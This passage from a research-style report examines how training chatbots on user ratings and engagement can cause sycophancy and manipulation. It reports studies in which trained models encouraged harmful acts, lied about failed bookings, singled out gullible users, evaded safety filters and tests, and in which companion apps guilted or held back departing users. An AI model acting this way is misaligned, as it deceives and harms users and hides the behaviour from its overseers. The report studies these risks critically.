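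Users also rate responses before the consequences appear. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with expressions of regret. But ratings were above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false. Users can mark down a mistake they have noticed, but someone who holds a false belief thinks it is true. The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so it doesn't prove that they preferred the risky one.

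Asking every user for a rating would remove self-selection, but polite users would still rate too generously. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chatbot they had just used. When it asked for a score, many gave a perfect 5. Scores inferred from their interview answers varied more and included a significant fraction of 1s and 2s. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) finds that users of Asta, a research assistant, often wrote feedback that read like a follow-up request rather than a judgment, such as asking it to add a historical component.

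### What company policies allow

The large chatbot companies all reserve some right to train on users' conversations. At three of them, a rating can override a user's privacy setting or add to what the company collects.

| Product | Ordinary chats | Chats with a rating or other feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even after an opt-out |
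| Claude, consumer plans | Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | Google may train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, Google still collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta AI | Meta may train on messages that people share with its AI features | Facebook's policy lists feedback to the AI among the data it collects |

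The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts. Anthropic has the same default for business customers, but it may still train on a conversation if the customer rates it with a thumbs up or down.

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on customers' chats by default, but that one exception was when a customer clicked a thumbs rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company now asks consumers whether it may use their chats. It separates ratings from user IDs before using them, and the permitted uses include training and studying user behaviour.

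Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated June 2026) and the accompanying privacy FAQ (last updated August 2026) describe more of the process than the other companies' pages. Human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years. A thumbs-down on Gemini can therefore lead a person to write a corrected example, which is very different from using the thumbs-down itself in a reward.

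*Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025, revised March 2026) covers training on messages shared with Meta's AI features. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, responses and feedback given to the AI, and that Meta will use information collected across its products to personalize features, content and ads.

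These policies state what companies may do with the data, not whether a thumbs-up becomes a reward, helps choose fine-tuning examples, or only directs an engineer to a bug. They therefore can't show that any current model was trained the way Han and colleagues trained theirs. They also add another selection effect. When ChatGPT users have opted out of training, OpenAI may train on their new conversations only if they gave feedback, so the data from those conversations is limited to times when an answer pleased or annoyed them enough to respond.

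## What models learn when the user's rating is the target

Ratings don't record why someone liked an answer, so training on them encourages any behavior that raises them. For example, models that Meta trained on users' heart reactions said goodbye at the wrong times.

### How far a reward shifts the answers

The strength of this effect follows from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty:

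trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing models, includes a short proof, and the idea behind it is simple. Take the best possible model and move a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between the two values of log(trained probability / starting probability). If the gain and the cost didn't balance, a small move in one direction or the other would improve the model, and it wouldn't be the best one. They balance for every pair of answers only if the formula holds.

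The formula is the same whether the reward measures correctness or human preference, and only the source of the reward differs (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

The numbers in this example are invented. A café owner asks a model about a plan that would lose money. The model initially gives a frank answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 30% of the time, and β is 0.5. The main reward, based on annotators' judgments, gives 1 point to the frank answer and 0 to the flattering one. The user reward does the opposite, and the company multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the main reward.

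| Weight on user reward | Frank, before dividing by Z | Flattering, before dividing by Z | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × exp(2) = 5.17 | 0.3 × exp(0) = 0.30 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.7 × exp(2) = 5.17 | 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.7 × exp(2) = 5.17 | 0.3 × exp(4) = 16.38 | 76% |

At weight 1, the two rewards' effects on flattery cancel out, so the model flatters as often as it did before training. A company that compared the model before and after training would see no harm, even though the main reward alone would have cut flattery to 5%.

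The starting share of flattery also matters. If the model had flattered only 1% of the time at first, a weight of 2 would raise that to 7%. But companies train repeatedly, often starting each round from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same effect as a single round with β divided by k. In the café example, a second round at weight 2 would raise flattery from 76% to 96%. In the paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds gave better answers, by an independent measure of quality, than a single round with a lower β.

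### Do people rate flattery higher?

The example assumes that users prefer the flattering answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant a version of GPT-4o that took their side or one that took the other side. Participants whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Each difference was about half a point on a scale of roughly seven points.

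They were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a reply about an imagined conflict, gave similar results. In these two experiments, Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so by that standard the higher-rated reply was the less accurate one. A warm, chatty tone did not significantly change the quality ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the verdict.

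The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. The instructions for the live chats, given in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), had one version treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore come from people disliking condemnation rather than liking flattery. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval.

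In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included a chatbot with no special instructions, though in a less personal setting. They had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.41 for the default and 3.76 for the objective version, and trust averaged 4.26 and 3.73. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default.

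The default version was already quite sycophantic. On two-option test questions, where 50% would be neutral, it agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct on 82% of questions, the default on 60% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%.

If these results hold more widely, training on ratings would push a frank model towards the default's agreeableness but give it little reward for becoming more agreeable than that. The lack of further reward is less certain, because the study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a small extra preference for flattery. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the objective version may have been rated lower partly for its tone. People exchanged about the same number of messages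 with every version, so a company that tracked only conversation length would have seen little difference.

### When training amplifies agreement

Even if raters usually prefer agreement, training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the formula above. For the café example, it becomes

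change in flattering share = p × (1 - p) × (E_flattering - E_frank) / Z

Here p is the starting share of flattering answers, and each E is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers of that type. At weight 2, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (54.6 - 7.4) / 21.6 = 0.46, so the share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 76%. The p × (1 - p) term is tiny when the model almost always gives frank answers at the start, so a model that is already confident in the correct answer has little sycophancy to amplify.

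Because E is an average of exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate it. Suppose every frank answer scores 1, while 95% of flattering answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Flattery scores much lower on average, and training at β = 1 reduces it from 30% to 24% of answers. But at β = 0.5, where training is heavier, the rare high scores raise it to 55%. A company that tested a lightly trained version would wrongly conclude that heavy training also reduces flattery.

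To find out how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. For each of these prompts, the researchers also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of answers generated. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the model more truthful.

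In that second result, reward models trained on comparisons favoured the correction on most prompts. This is evidence against a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy because a comparison can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one.

The effect of training is also hard to measure. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count does not separate how far the objection moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and that post-training mainly changes the firmness.

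Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users always do. A rater who shares a mistaken belief in a prompt will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, and the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share that belief. User ratings may therefore encourage sycophancy more than annotators' ratings do, but the researchers did not test their conjecture.

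As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is β × log(E_flattering / E_frank). In the café example at weight 2, that penalty is 1 point, which brings flattery back down to 30%, still above the 5% that the main reward alone would have achieved. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because users often imply their beliefs rather than state them. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

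### A model trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn to do for good ratings, besides agreeing with users, if a company trained it directly on those ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

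| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as heavy drinking or theft, and wants encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
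| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or gambling | Leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model had short conversations with the simulated users, and a language model in the user's role scored its answers from 1 to 10. The team treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated model until the scores stopped rising.

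Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is considering selling medication taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. So did models trained with a simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations, which suggests that the ratings caused the behaviour, rather than something specific to KTO.

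### Targeting a vulnerable minority

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Most real people who ask for help with an addiction presumably wouldn't, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful behaviour, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

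The model also learned to target gullible users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers in each group, the only visible difference was that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned even faster. When the opening situations were identical, the model could distinguish the groups only from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

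The tilting formula shows why such a small minority can be enough. It applies separately to each prompt, which includes any information the chatbot has about the user. Suppose that 2% of café owners give flattery a user reward of 2 and the other 98% give it 0. If the profile reveals which group a user belongs to, the trained model flatters the 2% in 76% of its answers and everyone else in 5.5%, so training raises the overall rate only from 5.5% to 6.9%. If the profile doesn't reveal the group, the minority has almost no influence, and everyone receives flattery in 5.9% of answers.

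A small change in the average is easy to miss, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed it. Scores often barely changed even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour, and the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original. These tests use general questions, which don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

### Why filtering gave mixed results

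Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in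 such weather. The filter was much worse at detecting this behavior.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter had a different weakness. It let through borderline conversations, and the model learned from them to write answers that the filter could flag as harmful once training was finished. A company could still catch those answers by running the filter on the finished model's conversations with its users, but outside testers couldn't, because they don't have those conversations.

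### How far to trust simulated ratings

These experiments are good evidence that models can learn manipulative strategies when ratings reward them, but much weaker evidence about how often real ratings reward them. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected problems. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

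They argue that only a small share of real users would need to behave this way. This is partly persuasive, but the simulated users rated every answer, whereas real users rate very few. A vulnerable 2% would affect real training only if they left enough ratings for the reward to reflect their habits, and if the reward picked up the cues that identify them. A system like Meta's heart predictor could at least pick up those cues, because it read the conversation as well as the answer.

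User ratings were also the only reward in most of the simulation runs. Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and Han and colleagues reported no similar behaviour. That is only mildly reassuring, because they measured safety with a general set of test prompts, and general tests failed to detect the targeted behaviour in the simulations.

Sharma and colleagues more directly tested one of Anthropic's standard reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that could distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that a broader reward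 can avoid strongly favouring harmful answers, as raw thumbs ratings do, without making them less common.

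## Training companion chatbots for longer and more frequent conversations

Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users, but two companies have described training on the behaviour of real ones, mainly to increase use rather than ratings. Both companies run companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, romance, role-play or entertainment. Someone talking to a fictional pirate mostly wants the conversation itself, so a long or repeated chat looks more like success than it would for someone asking about a café licence.

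### Chai's reply filter

In 2023, Chai Research ran an app where people talked to characters that played friends, mentors or fictional figures. The characters ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The company had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. Irvine and colleagues wanted to make the chatbot more engaging without paying annotators, so they derived their labels from users' behaviour.

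The main label came from the conversation log alone. When a user stopped writing, the last replies counted as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. With a cut-off of two, a conversation with ten replies gave eight engaging examples and two unengaging ones, regardless of why the user left. A second label counted a reply as bad if the user regenerated it. A third came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

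The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot drafted four replies to every message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, left GPT-J's weights unchanged, but it can greatly change how a chatbot talks. Suppose that 30% of drafts end with a teasing question and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of four drafts has such a question is 1 - 0.7⁴, so users would see one in 76% of replies. With 16 drafts, they would see one in 99.7%.

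Chai tested each filter against the unfiltered chatbot, usually for twelve hours. A reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, and the largest increase in any test was about 70%. Using ten times as much training data from the app's logs added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5.

Irvine and colleagues write that the 70% increase in length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The two figures come from different tests. For retention, Chai followed groups of new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 people in each, and compared three filters with no filter:

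| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A filter that avoided replies people wanted to replace raised retention twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. People may forgive an ordinary reply but give up on an app that keeps producing bad ones. The results for filters based on star ratings fit this explanation. Those that avoided the worst-rated replies lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while one that aimed for the full four stars had no clear effect.

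All these gains are relative, and the paper doesn't give the underlying retention rate. If 10 in 100 new users normally remained active on day 30, the best filter would have raised that to 13.

The averages also leave out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few of these very long conversations could distort an average, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but it also excludes the sessions in which compulsive use would be easiest to see.

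### From filtering replies to changing the weights

Chai has continued to judge its chatbots by retention. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three Chai chatbots, with 6 to 13 billion parameters each, take turns at random within the same conversation. Each reply built on what the other two models had already written. In a 30-day test, the mixture beat each model alone on time spent and on retention at day 20. It also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. However, the small models had Chai's fine-tuning and reply filter, and Lu and colleagues describe neither for GPT-3.5. The win over GPT-3.5 may therefore owe as much to tuning for engagement as to mixing.

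The company later moved from filtering replies to training the chatbot itself. In a press release, Chai Research credits several methods with more engaging conversations and better 30-day retention. They include direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to favour the preferred reply in each pair, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favours replies scoring above the average for the same prompt. More recently, Chai Research has announced reinforcement learning with ten times as much computing power on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In an interview on the company's news page, one of its researchers discusses optimizing models for retention. These statements are promotional, so they are good evidence of Chai's aims but weaker evidence of how well its methods work.

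### Meta's cycle

Meta's account is much more detailed. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the company built 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. Nie and colleagues say they aimed to raise engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth, which reflects how much active users interact with them.

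Neither can serve directly as a training reward. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, and the number of days on which someone opened the chatbot in a week doesn't say which reply brought them back. The team therefore estimates which replies people will find engaging, moves the model a small step in that direction, measures real use, and starts again. One cycle goes like this:

1. The team samples users' conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, because first impressions matter, and no single character may supply more than 3%.
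2. Annotators read these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. The team fits reward models to the annotators' choices, and separate models to user signals such as thumbs-up and whether the person wrote again.
4. Several candidate models write replies to recent user prompts, and the best-scoring replies become fine-tuning examples. Some candidates have 405 billion parameters, although the version that users meet has 70 billion. A short round of DPO then fixes urgent problems of safety and style.
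5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the next reply in a fixed conversation, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
6. The team compares the resulting checkpoints offline, and the best one goes into a seven-day A/B test on randomly chosen users.

Once Meta deploys a new version, it uses that version's conversations as material for the next cycle. Only the A/B test measures engagement itself, while all the earlier steps rely on predictions about single replies.

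The team first tried to find difficult training prompts by picking those whose replies had low average scores. But the reward model generally gave lower scores in long conversations, so this rule selected four times too many romantic and other role-play chats. The team now picks prompts for which the scores of the model's own replies vary widely. Switching the reinforcement learning method from an online form of DPO to GRPO raised breadth by another 1.5%.

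### What the A/B tests found

Before launch, the team relied mainly on annotators, who preferred the characters' replies to GPT-4o's in 37.4% of comparisons with version 3 and 46.2% with version 7. Meta released a product that still lost slightly more often than it won. The eight later versions had these results:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
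|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | -0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | -2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The win rates show how often the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's. Internal traffic comes from Meta's own staff and contractors.

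Six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth in Nie and colleagues' figures, although their text says seven did. Depth rose in every version except 12, and breadth in every version except 8. For four of the six (10, 11, 13 and 14), the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero on both measures.

Multiplying the eight lifts together gives a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. The lasting effect may be smaller, since a one-week test can't show whether people used a character more because it was better or because it was new. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people initially found warm chatbots more engaging, but that lead shrank by more than half. Meta's cumulative engagement curve also rose over these months, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates don't explain all of the rise.

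Some of the gain came from images. Version 9 could generate an image when a user asked for one, and Nie and colleagues attribute all of that version's 1.7% gain in breadth to this feature. Version 10 could also send images without being asked, which they call the main reason for its further 2.1% gain.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, but it was the only version to lower depth. Its win rate of just 43.7% on internal traffic was a warning sign. It had learned to score high with the reward model on one kind of conversation, in ways that did not carry over to another kind or to real use.

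The team responded by deciding that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and that a large gap between the two win rates is a red flag. The reward model has learned only from replies similar to those the chatbot already writes. A 71% win rate may therefore mean that the new version writes replies the reward model can't score reliably, while a 60% win rate probably reflects a modest change that the next batch of annotations can check.

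The reasoning is sound, but the 65% limit has little support. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 did not. The gap between the two win rates better distinguishes the failed version 12, at 27 points, from versions 14 and 11, at 11 and 3 points. But with only one clear failure to learn from, any threshold is partly a guess.

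The limit also guards against only one kind of error, which is raising a score that no longer predicts engagement. A version that raised engagement by making people unhappy when they left could still have an acceptable win rate of 60%.

### Why user signals stayed out of the direct reward

Meta had models that could predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message, and it could have rewarded the chatbot for both. The team decided against it because of four biases in the signals. Two of them can encourage bad behavior. Users tend to give a thumbs-up mostly to final answers and at the end of a conversation, so a model can earn more reward by skipping clarifying questions or flattering people. Han and colleagues' assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, had already exploited a similar pattern by saying goodbye at the wrong times.

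The other two biases, which come from the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood, make the signal less informative. Four candidate replies to the same message share that mood and most of that context, so a predictor that is accurate overall may be little help in choosing the best of the four.

Nie and colleagues still used the thumbs-up and next-message predictors as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for fine-tuning. Ranking is safer because it can only choose among replies that an existing model has written. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its own scored replies thousands of times, so the model can drift towards high-scoring replies that no earlier model would have produced.

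This weakens the influence of user signals without removing it. A reply that is likely to draw another message still has a better chance of becoming a training example, and so of changing the weights. The two predictors also largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better, which isn't surprising because Meta had asked those annotators to judge how engaging each reply was. Leaving the signals out of the direct reward probably made training more robust, but it didn't change the goal of training.

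A chatbot can develop unwanted habits during training even when the reward doesn't encourage them. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis earned no reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the earlier turns of the conversations contained emojis and the model copied and amplified them. Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

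### Changes in tone and ability

The characters became more cheerful. A language model acting as judge found positive sentiment in 47.3% of replies from version 1 and 63.0% from version 8. Lecturing replies fell by about 31%. The characters also kept to their descriptions better, with violations dropping from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Average reply length fell from 52 tokens (words or word fragments) at the start to 45 at the end, so longer replies do not explain the rise in use.

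The paper reports that needless refusals on user traffic fell, but it gives contradictory figures for the size of the drop. The text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%, while the figures for individual versions go from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

Not all of these changes can be attributed to engagement training. Annotators flagged refusals and rewrote replies that broke character, which would have improved those scores under almost any reward. None of the tone metrics measures sycophancy, so the rise in positive sentiment could reflect kindness, flattery or both.

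On standard tests of ability, version 7 did worse than Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size. By version 14, the characters' model had caught up in general knowledge and regained some ground in mathematics, but it had fallen further behind in programming:

| Test | General-purpose Llama | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
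| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

Meta mixed general-purpose training data into every version to limit such losses. Weaker programming ability hardly matters to someone chatting with a pirate character, but it shows that a version can increase engagement while getting worse at something else, which the A/B test would never reveal.

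Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare, such as whether people felt less lonely, slept worse or regretted the time they spent. They do describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and they screened conversations for unsafe content. The sentiment score describes the character's words, not the user's mood. Depth increases both when someone talks to a character instead of going out with friends and when someone enjoys half an hour of fiction before bed.

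### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, a companion app has a last chance to prolong the conversation. De Freitas points out in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* that a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to take it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often users say goodbye, using logs from three chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest.

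The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or ignored the goodbye. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

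The definition of manipulation is broad. In the most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot told users they were leaving too soon, but many friends say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, which are much harder to excuse, the character physically held the user back or refused to let them go.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and they randomly assigned the chatbot's response. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either one of these responses or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

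| Response to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as 14 times more messages, though these averages give nearly 16. Both multiples are large because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective response kept people chatting for about 80 extra seconds. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on long familiarity with the chatbot.

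Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other responses. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening even though the chatbot had just described grabbing the user's arm.

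A company that counted only messages would favour all these responses over a plain goodbye. If it also measured retention, it might drop the grabbing and pleading, since people said those would make them quit. It would probably keep "one more thing", which held people longest and did not make them more eager to leave the app. This prediction relies on what people said they would do after a single imagined exchange, and someone who met the same trick every night might well tire of it.

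De Freitas and colleagues name three possible causes of the behaviour: optimization of the model, instructions from developers, and side effects of fine-tuning. Their audit recorded only the apps' replies, so it does not show how the behaviour arose.

Training for engagement could teach chatbots to pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. Chai's 2023 labels counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing, so they would usually have favoured "one more thing" over a polite goodbye. An angry response from the user, such as "You can't stop me", would also have counted in the chatbot's favour. Yet Chai, which has openly optimized for engagement since then, had the lowest rate of the five apps that showed the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and some may have been clingy because their creators wrote them that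 way. Models can also learn the behaviour without any reward for it, because lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay.

A company could test the engagement explanation by sending the same goodbyes to checkpoints saved before and after engagement training, with the character descriptions unchanged. Neither Irvine and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report such a test.

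## A/B tests that choose checkpoints, system prompts and personality updates

A company can leave engagement out of every reward and still end up with a more engaging chatbot. If it tests several checkpoints on users and releases the one that the most people return to, it also releases whatever behaviors brought them back, even if no one has noticed those behaviors.

### How far selection can shift behaviour

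Suppose a company tests five equally varied candidates, meaning that their scores on an engagement metric are random draws from the same bell curve. The best of five such draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that sycophancy has a correlation of 0.5 with the metric. A candidate that is one standard deviation above average on the metric will then be, on average, half a standard deviation above average in sycophancy. For the winner, this gives

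expected extra sycophancy = 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations

If the candidates flatter users in 20% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the winner will do so in about 21.7% on average. This increase is easy to overlook, and in about a quarter of such tests the winner will flatter users less often than the average candidate.

Repetition makes the shift matter. If the company builds its next candidates from the winner, and they vary as much as before, the shifts add up:

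| Candidates per round | Winner's lead on the metric | Extra sycophancy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 4.7 |

Testing 20 candidates instead of five increases the shift by only 60%, but running five rounds instead of one multiplies it by five. In the example, five rounds with five candidates each would raise flattery from 20% of answers to nearly 29%.

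Real tests would probably shift behaviour less. A short test measures each candidate imperfectly, and if half the variation in scores is luck, the shift per round falls from 0.58 to 0.41. The correlation of 0.5 is also invented. The real one may be close to zero among candidates that are already agreeable, since Naveed and Fain found that users were no happier with strongly sycophantic versions than with the default.

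Developers can select for qualities they cannot precisely describe. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer it. The company wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not explain exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones.

### Checkpoints, system prompts and settings

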